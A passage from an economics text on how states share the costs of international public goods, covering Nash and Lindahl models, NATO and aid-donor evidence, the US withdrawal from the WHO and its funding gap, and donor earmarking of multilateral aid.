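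In Olson and Zeckhauser's theory, a state's size means how much it values the good. National income may be a reasonable proxy for this when the good is protection from invasion, but it is a bad one when the good is help for poor people abroad. Addison and colleagues found that donors with more equal incomes at home generally paid a larger share of the funding for the UN agencies and the development banks. Donors that directed more of their own aid to the poorest countries also paid more to the UN agencies and IDA. Higher income per head did not raise a donor's share.

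Small countries also have practical reasons to give through multilateral organisations. Van Dalen suggests that they do so because they cannot run their own programmes efficiently in many places. The United States can, and its own programmes let it choose the recipients and the conditions. A small donor may also get more attention for its money in a multilateral agency, where paying 5.7% of the bill makes Norway a major funder.

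Some of the money that large donors keep out of multilateral agencies therefore still serves the same cause. In van Dalen's data, the United States gave 48% of all the money for population programmes, well above its share of GDP, but very little of the multilateral funding. It would have looked like a cheap rider if judged only by the UN's accounts.

### Climate pledges

Chen and Zeckhauser tested the hypothesis on emissions cuts, which states contribute in kind, using governments' pledges for the 2015 Paris climate conference. They estimated how far each pledge would reduce emissions below the level expected without it, divided the reduction by national income, and ranked the countries by the result.

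Countries with higher national income tended to pledge more relative to their size, with a correlation of 0.34 across 106 countries. When Chen and Zeckhauser controlled for income per head, vulnerability to climate change and pollution, the sample shrank to 66 countries. The correlation, now calculated with Kendall's statistic, was 0.11, just short of significance at the 5% level. Countries more exposed to floods, droughts and rising seas did not pledge more relative to their exposure.

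Part of this result may come from how Chen and Zeckhauser handled missing numbers. They ranked countries whose pledges contained no reduction goal below all those that gave one, and countries that made no pledge lower still. If small, poor countries were less likely to state a figure, perhaps because they lacked the staff to calculate one, this method would make them look like free riders. The reductions also depend on forecasts of what each country would otherwise have emitted. For China, the forecasts that Chen and Zeckhauser cite for 2030 range from 8 to 18 billion tons.

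### Which pattern fits which body

Large states tend to pay more than their share when each state provides its own contribution and much of the benefit reaches everyone. This pattern appears in NATO before 1967 and again since about 2011, in peacekeeping outside the UN and, more tentatively, in climate pledges. It weakens when a contribution mainly protects the country that makes it, as NATO's conventional forces did after 1967.

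When members split a common bill by percentages, the burden depends on the percentages they negotiated. The United States paid much less than its proportionate share of NATO's infrastructure costs, but it is charged a higher percentage of UN peacekeeping costs than of the regular UN budget.

Voluntary funding of aid agencies follows neither pattern closely. Between 1970 and 1999 a few small, committed donors paid several times their share of GDP, while the United States paid much less than its share and many other small countries paid little. The agencies therefore depended on a handful of governments whose size does not explain their generosity, and a policy change in one of them could matter more than its share of world income would suggest.

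## How states respond when others give more or less

When an agency depends on a few generous governments and one of them stops paying, the harm depends on how the others respond. The Nash and Lindahl models predict different responses. In the Nash model, a government decides alone and gives more when others give less, because the good has become scarcer. In the Lindahl model, a government responds only to the share of each dollar it must cover itself. Economists have used this difference to test which model fits military alliances and aid donors, and the American exit from the WHO offers a chance to compare the predictions with actual contributions.

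### What each model predicts

Economists call the rule that links a country's gift to everyone else's its reaction function. Suppose a country has income w and puts weight a on the public good, while the others give S in total. The first-order condition for its gift g is a/(g + S) = (1 − a)/(w − g), which gives

g = aw − (1 − a)S.

In Example A, where w is 10 and a is ½, this becomes g = 5 − S/2. If one country stops paying, the other raises its gift from 3.33 to 5. It replaces half of the lost 3.33, and the total falls from 6.67 to 5.

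For the remaining country, losing a dollar of someone else's gift is like losing a dollar of income. It takes the share 1 − a out of its own consumption and lets the public good shrink by the rest. When several contributors remain, they split the loss between them and replace more of it. If k countries keep giving and all have the weight a, together they replace

k(1 − a) / (k(1 − a) + a)

of each lost dollar. With a = ½, four remaining contributors replace 80% and nine replace 90%. With a = 0.1, even one replaces 90%. An organisation with many voluntary donors should therefore lose very little when one leaves, if the pure model is right.

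A country gains by leaving. In Example A, its payoff rises from 1.90 to 1.96 because it keeps all its income and still benefits from the 5 that the other country pays for. The other country's payoff falls from 1.90 to 1.61. The Nash model does not include this temptation to leave. A government that expected the others to make up the shortfall would have a reason to leave, and the others would have a reason to leave the shortfall unfilled to discourage further exits.

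Countries replace less of a lost contribution when costs rise with the amount a country contributes, as they do for soldiers or emission cuts. In Example B, the small country replaces only about a fifth of the loss if the big one withdraws.

Private returns to giving have a similar effect. Suppose each country in Example A also gains influence from its own gift, so that its payoff is ln c + ln G + ln g. Both give 6. If one stops, the other raises its gift only to 6.67, because the influence it gains was already reason enough to give most of that amount.

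With the payoffs of Example A, by contrast, a Lindahl country that must cover a share s of the cost asks for the total G at which its own bill, sG, equals aw, so it pays 5 whatever its share. It wants a total of 10 if its share is one half and 20 if its share is a quarter. If its share is one half and its partner leaves, its share rises to 100%, it still pays 5, and the total falls from 10 to 5.

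| How the remaining country behaves | Gift before | Gift after | Share of the loss replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, shared benefit only | 3.33 | 5 | 50% |
| Nash, with a private benefit from giving | 6 | 6.67 | 11% |
| Lindahl | 5 | 5 | 0% |

The zero in the last row comes from the logarithmic payoff. A country that found the good harder to do without would pay more as its share rose, and so replace some of the lost funding.

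### Tests on armies and aid budgets

McGuire and Groth (1985), in *A Method for Identifying the Public Good Allocation Process within a Group*, set out to infer from data which process a group uses to fund its public good. The payoffs of Example A show what such a test can look for. Adding S to both sides of the reaction function gives the total that a Nash country wants:

G = a(w + S).

The total that a Lindahl country wants is

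G = aw/s.

The first equation contains the other countries' gifts and the second contains the country's share of the cost. With yearly figures for income and spending, an economist can estimate both and see which fits better. Neither equation is a special case of the other, so economists can't choose between them by testing whether one of their coefficients is zero. They often use a non-nested test, which adds one model's predictions to the other model to see whether they explain anything it missed. The test sometimes rejects both models or neither.

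Sandler and Murdoch (1990), in *Nash-Cournot or Lindahl Behavior?*, ran tests of this kind on ten NATO allies for 1956 to 1987. The results supported the Nash model for five allies and gave no evidence of Lindahl behaviour for any. For all ten, a Nash model with joint products, in which a country's own forces also bring it private benefits, did better than the model with a purely shared benefit.

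The joint-product result is the stronger of the two, because it holds for every ally and agrees with the evidence on burdens after 1967. The finding for five of the ten allies is harder to interpret, because the other five did not cooperate in Lindahl's sense either, so something outside both models may have driven their budgets. The data also cover only thirty-two years, which is short for such a test, and they span the 1967 change of strategy, which should have altered how the allies reacted to one another.

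Economists later applied the approach to foreign aid, using data on 15 large donors for 1970 to 2001 and adding a third model in which bureaucratic decisions determine the budget. Many donors fitted the Nash model, a few fitted the bureaucratic one and none fitted Lindahl's. Donors also gained private benefits from their gifts to multilateral organisations, even though these organisations pool the money. Many donors gave more when others gave more, whereas a pure Nash state would give less.

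*Darlings and Orphans* found the same tendency in aid to individual countries. When other donors increased their direct aid, a given donor significantly increased its own, mostly within the same year. The effect was strongest among large donors and for recipients that were already popular. Donors may follow one another because having many donors makes a country look like a safe place to spend money, or because none wants to be absent. Either motive makes the others less likely to replace a departing donor's aid, since they may leave too.

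All these models treat a state as a single decision-maker with one set of preferences. In *An Econometric Technique for Comparing Median Voter and Oligarchy Choice Models*, Murdoch, Sandler and Hansen (1991) compared a model in which the preferences of the voter in the middle of the political spectrum determine military spending with one in which those of a small ruling group do. Some of the ten NATO allies they studied fitted the first model, some the second and some neither. A change of government could therefore alter a country's reaction function even if nothing changed abroad.

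### Evidence for cooperation

Some evidence does favor cooperation. *Burden Sharing in NATO* (Papanastasiou, Lazaridis and Karagiorgos, 2003) cites a 1991 study of the alliance by Gonzalez and Mehay that found more support for a cooperative view of the allies than for Olson and Zeckhauser's model.

Papanastasiou and colleagues argue that even the heavy American burden is compatible with cooperation. In their model the allies reach a Lindahl equilibrium, in which each pays according to its own benefit. Whether richer allies pay a larger fraction of their income depends on how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. If a 1% rise in income lowers that value by more than 1%, a richer ally's willingness to pay for defence rises faster than its income, and so does its contribution.

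Pooled estimates based on how households in 14 NATO countries divide their spending between food, rent, travel and other goods imply that a 1% rise in income lowers the value of an extra dollar by roughly 1.6% to 1.75%. At 1.6%, a country with twice the private consumption of another would pay about three times as much for the same defence.

This shows that an uneven burden does not prove the allies failed to cooperate, but it is not evidence that they did cooperate. Papanastasiou and colleagues assume a Lindahl equilibrium and never test it against the alternative. Their estimate comes from shopping baskets and compares rich people with poor people, whereas the dispute in NATO is mainly between large and small countries. They acknowledge an earlier finding that the statistic they estimate does not intrinsically measure the size of welfare gains, which is what they need it for.

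### Low valuation or free riding?

Researchers observe only what a government pays, so they can't tell from a small contribution alone whether the government values the good highly but leaves others to pay for it, or doesn't value the good much.

Suppose a country with an income of 10 gives 1 while the others together give 3. If it is a Nash country, the reaction function implies that its weight on the good, a, is (1 + 3)/(10 + 3), or 0.31. If it pays a Lindahl share, it gives the fraction a of its income, so a is 0.1. The payment alone therefore doesn't show whether the country values the good highly and free-rides or values it little and pays its full share.

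Researchers can learn even less from payments of zero. If others give 3, a Nash country with an income of 10 gives nothing for any weight between 0 and 0.23.

The two explanations can be told apart by how a country responds when the others change their gifts. If the others raise theirs from 3 to 4, the Nash country with a weight of 0.31 cuts its gift from 1 to 0.31, while the Lindahl country still gives 1. Tests on NATO and aid therefore use many years of data instead of a single budget.

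The others' gifts usually change for a reason, and that reason may also affect the country under study. A Soviet arms build-up would make every NATO ally value defence more, so their budgets would rise together. In the example, if the scare that led the others to give 4 also raised the Nash country's weight from 0.31 to 0.36, its gift would stay at 1 and it would look like a Lindahl country. A larger scare would raise its gift, and it would seem to be following its partners. Each ally's budget also affects the others'. Murdoch and colleagues used two-stage least squares, a standard technique for dealing with this two-way influence. It works only if the researcher can find something that changes the others' spending and has no separate effect on the country under study.

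Economists usually start from the members' incomes and tastes and work out the contributions that follow. McGuire (2002) instead assumes a Nash equilibrium and works out what mix of members could have produced it. The results depend heavily on that assumption. Almost any set of payments is a Nash equilibrium for some set of tastes, so a researcher who assumes Nash behaviour will nearly always find tastes to match, as Shami and Lazebnik did for the UN.

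### How the United States left the WHO

The best evidence would come from a large payer that left for reasons unrelated to the other members' budgets. The US exit from the WHO comes fairly close. *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, a fact sheet from the US health department (HHS), attributes the decision to the organisation's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence. President Trump signed the order on 20 January 2025, and the department says the United States formally left on 22 January 2026, after a year's notice.

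The date of the US withdrawal from the WHO is in some dispute. The Congressional Research Service gives 1 January 2026. The WHO does not treat the exit as complete. A notice on its web pages gives 22 January as the "stated effective date" and adds that its governing bodies have yet to consider the matter. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided that the country first met its financial obligations for the current year, which it has not done. According to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*, a committee of WHO members agreed in May 2026 that the United States, which it still treated as a member, would lose its vote from May 2027 if about $280 million in dues remained unpaid.

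### The money lost

The United States paid the WHO in two ways, and both stopped. Its dues were 22% of the total that members owed. WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025), a set of draft calculations, puts that total at about $574 million for 2025, so the American share was about $126 million.

The United States also gave money voluntarily. Health Policy Watch's *African nations ask WHO for increased funding* reports that for 2024–25 it had committed $154 million to the WHO's base budget, which pays for its regular programmes, and $235 million to its emergency operations. That is about $195 million a year, though the government did not pay all of it. The WHO lost roughly $320 million a year in dues and gifts combined.

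Dues are worth more to the WHO than gifts of the same size because it can spend them on anything. WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) reports that a fall in dues made the organisation rely more on tightly earmarked gifts. Because it could not move that money to neglected areas, it was left with a gap in funding for existing staff.

### What the other members added

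The draft calculations of WHO dues leave out the American share. Under this approach, which WHO officials call the "78% model," the other members owe what they would have owed anyway, and the budget shrinks to fit. If they had divided the American share among themselves, each member's bill would have risen by 28%, and Germany's for 2026 would have been about $50 million instead of $39 million.

In May 2025 the World Health Assembly, in which all members vote, approved a 20% increase in members' dues, worth about $90 million a year according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*. The increase was not a response to the US exit, although it equals about 71% of the lost $126 million. WHO (2025) traces it to a 2022 plan, under which members agreed to raise dues in steps until they cover half of the base budget by 2030–31, so the other members would have owed the same if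 the United States had stayed.

More than half of the extra $90 million comes from China. Its dues rise from $87.6 million in 2025 to $137.8 million in 2026 in the draft calculations, which makes it the largest payer of dues. About $27 million of that increase comes from a new UN scale of assessments, which raised China's share from 15% to 20%, and about $23 million comes from the general 20% rise in dues. Brazil's share fell so far that it will pay less despite the general rise. Health Policy Watch's *China's 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* reports that China resisted the general rise, which suggests it was not eager to fill the American gap.

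Voluntary contributions are a better measure because each government decides on them each time. In May 2025 the WHO announced new pledges for 2025–28. BusinessWorld lists $40 million from Switzerland, $13.5 million from Sweden, $8 million from Angola and $6 million from Qatar, along with pledges from private foundations. Together, the four governments pledged about $17 million a year.

China also announced $500 million, but its diplomats told reporters that the sum included its compulsory dues and support for other projects. At the 2026 rate, China's dues alone would use up that amount in less than four years. Liu notes in *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* that China's voluntary donations remained low in 2025.

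Larger pledges came before the American order, so they cannot count as a reaction to it. Cyprus Mail's *WHO receives 1 billion in pledges for next budget* (2024) reports $700 million pledged at an event in Berlin in October 2024, three months before the order, on top of $300 million from the European and African Unions. Germany promised at least €360 million.

| Flow | $ million a year |
|---|---|
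| American dues lost (2025 rate) | 126 |
| American voluntary money lost (2024–25 commitments) | 195 |
| Rise in other members' dues, planned since 2022 | 90 |
| New pledges from four governments, May 2025 | 17 |

A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the other members replaced a third of the loss. Without the planned rise in dues, the figure is about 5%. The 5% excludes money from foundations and whatever China adds beyond its dues, but it also excludes the cuts that other donors made at the same time.

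A WHO oversight committee, quoted by Health Policy Watch, attributes an 18% fall in available financing to the American freeze and smaller voluntary contributions from other donors. Germany has been the largest government contributor since the United States left, and is now reducing its support. *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that the draft budget for 2027 cuts the fund that covers Germany's voluntary contributions to the WHO, among other things, by 15.3% to €47.3 million. German dues barely change, and the government has kept its grant to the WHO's pandemic centre in Berlin at €15 million after halving it the year before.

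### What the WHO cut

The organisation reduced its planned base budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, a cut of $1.1 billion, or 21%. The American exit accounts for well under half of this. American dues at the new rate would have come to about $303 million over two years, and earlier American commitments to the base budget add $154 million. The rest of the cut reflects falling gifts from other donors and a planned budget that may have been too ambitious.

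Even the smaller budget is not fully funded. In early 2025 the WHO expected a $1.8 billion gap for 2026–27 (Devex, *WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years*). By May 2026 the base budget was $420 million short and emergency operations were $553 million short (Sassmannshausen 2026, *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts*). The Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79* puts the WHO's 2025 spending at $3.4 billion and its revenue at $3.1 billion, so the WHO has also been using up its reserves.

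By March 2026 more than 2,500 people had left the WHO, about half of them because it abolished their posts, and managers expected to lose nearly a quarter of the staff by mid-year. Headquarters shrank from 67 departments to 36, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap*. The WHO stopped leading some clinical trials, including trials of tuberculosis treatments, and handed other work to UN agencies or national partners.

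The cuts reached the work that most resembles a pure public good. The WHO's contingency fund, which pays for the first days of an outbreak, held less than $20 million by May 2026, against a target of $100 million. That month the WHO declared an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda an international emergency. The budget cuts were deepest at headquarters, at 16%. The Center for Global Development criticises the depth of the headquarters cuts because it thinks the WHO should concentrate on global leadership and health security and leave more work within countries to others.

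### Comparing the exit with the models

Example A predicts that the remaining contributors replace half of what a departing one gave, and the pure Nash model predicts a larger share when there are many of them. The WHO's members have so far replaced perhaps a twentieth. This is much closer to the Lindahl row of the table, but there are better explanations than that WHO members had been paying Lindahl shares.

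The exit came when several governments were cutting aid for other reasons. Germany's draft budget, for example, grows by 5.9% because of defence, but its health ministry has to make savings. In the model, this means S and a fell at about the same time, and a small fall in a can hide the reaction to a fall in S. Suppose one of ten countries with incomes of 10 and weights of ½ stops paying. The other nine would normally raise their total from 8.18 to 9. If their weight on the good fell from 0.5 to 0.47, they would still give 8.18 and appear not to have reacted. The WHO evidence therefore can't rule out Nash behaviour. Either way, the organisation lost the money, so it could not rely on other members to replace it as the pure model suggests.

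Private returns to giving probably matter more. By 2025, donors had tied 91% of the WHO's voluntary money to specified uses. A government that pays for a polio programme it has chosen doesn't see a missing American contribution to tuberculosis research as its problem. The version of Example A with private benefits predicts a replacement of 11%, which is close to what happened. Sandler and Murdoch's finding that joint-product models fit every ally better also supports this explanation.

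Governments cannot adjust their dues quickly, because members set dues by vote, using a scale that the UN revises every three years. The adjustment that the Nash model describes can therefore take place only in voluntary contributions.

Some replacement may also have happened outside the WHO's accounts. Some surveillance work has moved to Germany, and some health worker training has moved to an academy in France. If a host government pays for work that the WHO used to do, the world keeps part of the public good, even though the payment does not appear in the WHO's revenue.

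WHO members may also expect the United States to return. In 1949 and 1950 seven Soviet-bloc states tried to leave the WHO, which listed them as inactive and let them back a few years later for a fraction of their unpaid dues. The United States has a similar history with UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. It stopped paying in 2011 after the members admitted Palestine, rejoined in 2023 and, according to the Congressional Research Service, withdrew again in July 2025. A government that thinks the largest payer will come back has little reason to commit to permanently higher payments, and some reason to fear that paying more would make it easier for that payer to stay away.

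The WHO's members will vote in May 2027 on the next rise in dues, for 2028–29. That rise is also part of the schedule agreed in 2022, so only a larger increase than planned would show that members had begun to replace the American money.

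## Private returns to giving: earmarked money and influence

Every government gains when a vaccination campaign stops an outbreak in Mali, but only those that paid for it can claim credit with voters and have a say in where the clinics go. The gift yields joint products, a public benefit and a private one, as NATO's conventional forces did. When the standard model includes the private benefit, it predicts larger gifts, and states cut their own giving by less when others give more. The private benefit also helps to explain why donors earmark so much of the money they give to international organisations.

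### Adding a private return to the model

Let B(g) be the private benefit a country gets from its own gift g, which no other country shares. Its government now gives until the value of another dollar of consumption equals the country's benefit from adding that dollar to the total plus the marginal private benefit, B′(g).

Take n identical countries with income w and the payoff ln c + ln G + b ln g, so that B(g) is b ln g. The number b measures how much a country cares about the private benefit, and at b = 0 the choices are those of Example A. The first-order condition is

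1/c = 1/G + b/g,

and in the Nash equilibrium each country gives

g = w(1 + nb) / (n + 1 + nb).

At the joint optimum, each state gives w(1 + b)/(2 + b). Private benefits raise this optimal gift because they are part of its value, but they raise the equilibrium gift faster, so the gap between the two narrows.

The ratio of private to total benefit shows by how much. Call it ρ. It is the private benefit of another dollar divided by the benefit of that dollar to all countries, private and shared together. A government that decides alone counts the whole private benefit but only one nth of the shared one, so it counts

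ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

of what its gift is worth to the group. With ten countries and a pure public good, this is 10%. If half of the benefit is private, it is 55%, and if all of it is private the government's own choice is already the best one for the group. With the payoff above, ρ equals b/(1 + b). The table uses incomes of 10.

| b | Private share of benefit (ρ) | Equilibrium gift, two countries | Optimal gift | Equilibrium as share of optimum, two countries | Same, ten countries |
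|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.33 | 5 | 67% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 4.29 | 5.56 | 77% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 5 | 6 | 83% | 63% |
| 1 | 50% | 6 | 6.67 | 90% | 79% |
| 4 | 80% | 8.18 | 8.33 | 98% | 96% |

The ratio measures the shortfall correctly only if one country's private benefit does not harm the others. Better laboratories in the donor's own country meet this condition, but influence over an agency may not, because a bigger say for Norway can mean a smaller say for Brazil. Suppose each of two countries loses as much from its partner's influence as the partner gains. This loss does not change either country's gift, because each takes the other's gift as fixed. But the gains and losses from influence cancel out for the pair, so the optimal gift stays at 5 whatever b is. At b = 0.5, rivalry for influence brings giving to exactly that level. At b = 1, both countries give 6, which is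 too much.

### Weaker offsetting, and gifts that attract gifts

In Example A, a country that loses 2 units of income to its partner cuts its gift by the full 2 and consumes as much as before. With b = 1, it cuts its gift from 6 to 4.65 and its consumption by the remaining 0.65, because its partner's gifts can't replace the private benefit of its own. Total giving barely changes, from 12 to 12.06, but the poorer country is now clearly worse off than the richer one.

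Compulsory dues also start to affect total funding. If both countries owe dues of 2 that bring no private benefit, they cut their voluntary gifts from 6 to 4.59 each, and the total rises from 12 to 13.2. In the pure model, dues of that size leave the total unchanged.

Private returns can even make one government's gift encourage another's. This happens when the private benefit grows with what others give, as it might if a seat on the board of a large fund is worth more than a seat on the board of a small one. Suppose a country's payoff, in money, is

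c + ½G + (2.5 + S/4)g − ½g²,

where S is what the other country gives. The government then gives 2 + S/4, which rises with S. Two such countries give 2.67 each, and if one leaves, the other drops to 2. The organisation loses 3.33, more than the departing country ever paid. The finding that many aid donors give more when others do fits this version better than the pure model, although common events such as a famine could produce the same pattern.

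### How earmarking creates a private return

A government that pays into an agency's core budget gets little that other members don't get. If it earmarks the money, it can choose the country, theme and timing. *The Effectiveness of Core and Earmarked Funding in Multilateral Development Cooperation* (Ihl, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how specific these choices can be. A donor may fund work on climate change in general or only the repair of climate damage, work across Asia or only in India, a whole programme or a single project. Some donors pay for particular staff.

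The Nordic Trust Fund at the World Bank shows how donors can gain influence by earmarking money. In *The rise of multi-bi aid and the proliferation of trust funds*, Reinsberg, Michaelowa and Eichenauer describe how the Scandinavian countries put up $20 million to bring human rights into the Bank's projects, a subject on which its member states disagree. Neither the fund nor its free-standing projects formally needed the approval of the Bank's board, though the Nordic director asked the other members, as a courtesy, whether they objected. To do the same through the core budget, these governments would have had to persuade the board.

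Ministers also care about when money counts as spent. A payment into a trust fund, an account that an agency keeps apart from its core money, counts as spending at once, even if nobody has yet designed the projects. Reinsberg and colleagues cite a Dutch official whose government had decided to spend 15% more on education aid and used trust funds because it found it hard to spend so much through its own programmes.

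The UN's early technical assistance programmes were voluntary, but donors could not earmark their contributions. According to Graham's *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations* (2024), a summary of her 2023 book, UN bodies began to relax this rule in the 1960s, after supporters of the UN such as the Netherlands and Sweden offered money for specific purposes. In *The institutional design of funding rules at international organizations*, Graham argues that states wanting to expand the UN's work had more reason to offer donors flexibility than states wanting to restrain it.

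Earmarked aid became substantial only after the Cold War. Reinsberg and colleagues count almost none in the early 1990s and $19 billion in 2012, equal to nearly 60% of the unrestricted money donors gave to multilateral bodies. Their figures for the 1990s miss a fifth or more of all aid, but they undercount every kind of aid about equally. OECD figures used by Ihl and colleagues show that earmarked money rose from 32% of what rich donors gave to multilateral organisations in 2013 to 49% in 2022.

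Graham (2015), in *Money and multilateralism*, argues that the shift from dues to earmarked gifts changes who governs the UN. Members decide together how to use dues, but each donor decides alone how to use its earmarked gift, so the UN becomes "increasingly bilateral" even though its voting rules stay the same. A few donors hold much of this power. Three of them supplied 38% of all voluntary money for the UN system in 2022, according to The Global Observatory's *Why UN Financing Matters For Effective Multilateralism* (2024).

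### Which donors earmark, and why

Between 2006 and 2012, Canada, Norway and Spain sent more than 20% of their aid through earmarked gifts to international organisations, while Korea, Japan and France sent very little of theirs this way. In *The use of multi-bi aid by France*, Eichenauer and Reinsberg (2015) tested sixteen explanations for such differences using data on 23 donors from 1990 to 2012. They found that countries with an independent aid agency and a more transparent government earmarked more. European Union members earmarked less, perhaps because they already pay for joint aid through the EU budget.

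Donors with strong political motives also gave less earmarked aid. Eichenauer and Reinsberg think such donors prefer to hand out favours themselves. A government that wants to reward an ally doesn't need an agency in between, so the private return from earmarking looks more like control over an agency's programme and credit at home.

In an OECD survey that Reinsberg and colleagues cite, most aid agencies openly named influence over the organisations they fund as a key motive for earmarking, and it was the reason they gave most often. Donors also earmark to make their contributions visible. After the Cold War, aid lost its strategic purpose and some of its public support, and ministers needed results that they could present as their own country's work.

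Bayram and Graham (2017), in *Financing the United Nations*, find that a state is more likely to give voluntarily when it disagrees with the governing majority over what the organisation does or what it should cost. Their evidence comes from two experiments and a study of American payments to the UN from 1945 to the 1980s. Compulsory funding suits a state that agrees with the majority. Disagreement over policy matters most for earmarking. In the model, b grows with the distance between a donor's wishes and those of the majority.

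If donors restrict their gifts to gain control, those that have control by other means should restrict them less. Thorvaldsdottir presented a test of this in 2025, using data on the nationality of UN staff. Donors with more of their nationals on an agency's staff attach looser conditions to their money, even when those staff don't work on policy. This is a correlation, and trust could also explain it, since a donor that trusts an agency might both send it people and restrict its money less.

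### What the conditions cost

Each earmarked gift can bring its own agreement, accounts and reports. In June 2013 the World Bank had more than 900 active trust funds. Pooling money from several donors would spread the work, but Reinsberg and colleagues find that most earmarked money came from single-donor gifts. The fees agencies charge often don't cover the cost of this work, so agencies pay part of it from core money. They accept such gifts anyway because individual departments negotiate them, and a department that brings in its own money grows and depends less on senior managers.

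*Earmarked funding and the control-performance trade-off in international development organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) examines 7,571 projects at the World Bank, three regional development banks and IFAD. Earmarked projects cost more to supervise and performed worse. Donors that requested extra reports to ensure good value got less value.

Linnér and Reinsberg (2026), in *Earmarked Funding at the United Nations*, report that when the earmarked share of an organisation's money rises by 30 percentage points, outside assessors rate its management and procedures significantly lower, though its output holds steady. They also report that core-funded projects of the UN Development Programme (UNDP) raised human development in the surrounding area, while earmarked projects had no comparable effect. Ihl and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and also found core money more effective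 at the project level.

Some of the difference may arise because donors use earmarked funds heavily in wars and fragile states, where any project is likely to struggle. The UNDP comparison matches areas by location, and Heinzel and colleagues apply a statistical method to the World Bank data intended to separate the effect of earmarking from the choice of projects. Both make selection a less likely explanation, but much of this research comes from Reinsberg and his co-authors, so the papers are not fully independent evidence.

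From 2002 to 2012, earmarked aid was about as volatile as core multilateral aid. Reinsberg and colleagues measured how much each donor's giving varied around its average, and found a median variation of 0.41 for earmarked aid, 0.39 for core multilateral aid and 0.22 for aid that donors gave directly to other countries. Recessions and budget deficits had no clear effect on earmarked aid. But these are national totals, and a donor can keep its total steady while moving money from one agency to another. Eichenauer and Reinsberg found that new aid ministers tend to cut earmarked aid, which is easier to reduce than other items. Earmarked aid also looks more volatile in later years, since earmarked gifts to the UN fell sharply after the surge for Ukraine.

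### Does earmarked money add to core money or replace it?

Defenders of earmarking say it brings in money that donors would otherwise keep at home, while critics say donors are relabeling gifts they would have made anyway. An extension of Example A shows that both can be right.

Suppose an agency first accepts only core gifts, which bring no private benefit, and then also accepts earmarked gifts, which bring a private benefit of b = 0.25. Each earmarked dollar supplies half as much of the shared good as a core dollar, because some of it pays for extra administration and some for projects that matter mainly to the donor.

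| | Core gifts only | Core and earmarked gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Core gift of each country | 3.33 | 1.43 |
| Earmarked gift of each country | 0 | 2.86 |
| Agency's revenue | 6.67 | 8.57 |
| Shared good supplied | 6.67 | 5.71 |

The agency's revenue rises by 29%, so its managers see new money. But two-thirds of each earmarked gift replaces core giving, and the supply of the shared good falls by 14%. Supply rises instead if an earmarked dollar does at least 78% as much for the shared good as a core dollar. No study estimates this ratio for a real agency.

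Reinsberg and colleagues followed 21 donors from 1990 to 2012 and found that earmarked aid rose alongside other aid rather than displacing it. In years when a donor gave $100 million more core aid than usual, it also gave about $22 million more earmarked aid. Core aid also grew faster among donors that earmarked more, by roughly $33 million a year for each billion dollars of earmarked aid.

Reinsberg and colleagues treat these results only as correlations. A government that expands its whole aid budget gives more through every channel. Their method controls for fixed differences between donors and for a trend common to all of them, but not for aid budgets that grow faster in some countries than in others. Earmarking could therefore have displaced core money even though the two rose together. The study also found that donors with more earmarked aid started out with less core aid than expected,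 which is consistent with displacement.

Ihl and colleagues' data also show no absolute decline in core aid, which rose in constant prices from $40 billion in 2013 to $53 billion in 2021. Earmarked aid rose by almost the same amount, from $19 billion to $33 billion. In 2022 earmarked aid rose by another $15 billion, while core aid fell by $2 billion. These figures cover all multilateral bodies, including the World Bank, whereas the UN's compulsory dues have stagnated.

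Graham's history offers a way to reconcile the figures. Earmarks began as a supplement that let the UN do more, and decades later donors used the same rules to replace unrestricted money and constrain the UN's work. In 2018 UN members adopted a Funding Compact, under which donors would give more core money in return for better reporting, but the core share of voluntary funding has since fallen. Graham nonetheless expects a return to core funding to shrink the UN's total income, because donors now use earmarked gifts in place of their own aid programmes. If so, much of the earmarked money adds to the UN's income without adding to total aid.

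Falling aid budgets are a harder test than the years of growth that Reinsberg and colleagues studied. In the example, if both governments care a tenth less about the shared good, their core gifts drop by 18% and their earmarked gifts rise by 3%. In 2025, rich donors' core contributions had a record fall, steeper than the projected fall in all funding for the UN's development and humanitarian work. This is consistent with the example, though the two figures cover different sets of donors and agencies.

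### Which goods the money buys

Donors tend to earmark money for benefits they can locate. Reinsberg and colleagues find that 85% of earmarked money is for a particular country. Eichenauer and Reinsberg put the average for rich donors at 60%. They also warn that agencies with little core money lack the means to produce knowledge and international standards. A standard for testing a vaccine helps every country a little but gives no donor a visible project such as a clinic. Little of its benefit is private to the donor, so it is among the goods that voluntary giving supplies worst.

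Earmarking can also direct money to global goods. Funds with several donors put more into worldwide programmes than the agencies' core budgets do, and the Global Environment Facility and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria both grew out of this kind of giving. Some poorer countries object that the World Bank's work on climate change diverts the Bank from fighting poverty, and they have little say over trust funds.

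An agency can also undo a donor's choice by shifting its core money. If donors earmark 40 million of its 100 million dollars for treatment, and it wants to split its spending equally between treatment and surveillance, it adds 10 million of core money to treatment and spends the other 50 million on surveillance. This may be why the UN spent its earmarked and core money in almost the same regional proportions between 2006 and 2012, although agencies may equally have chosen core projects to please their donors. An agency with too little core money cannot fully make this adjustment. If donors earmark 85 million, including 70 million for treatment, it can spend at most 30 million on surveillance. UNICEF and the World Food Programme are in this position, since donors restrict well over four-fifths of their income.

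Linnér and Reinsberg propose loosening the conditions on gifts while keeping the private return to donors. Donors would earmark for broad themes or pay into pooled funds, and agencies would give more public credit for core gifts. In the model, pooling makes each earmarked dollar contribute more to the shared good, and public credit gives donors some of the private return b on core gifts. The Center on International Cooperation goes further, proposing that the next Secretary-General refuse any condition that stops the UN from carrying out what its members have agreed. The UN loses the gift if the donor cares more about the condition than about the work, and Bayram and Graham's findings suggest that this is often true of donors who earmark.

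## Compulsory dues: the formula, and why states still fail to pay

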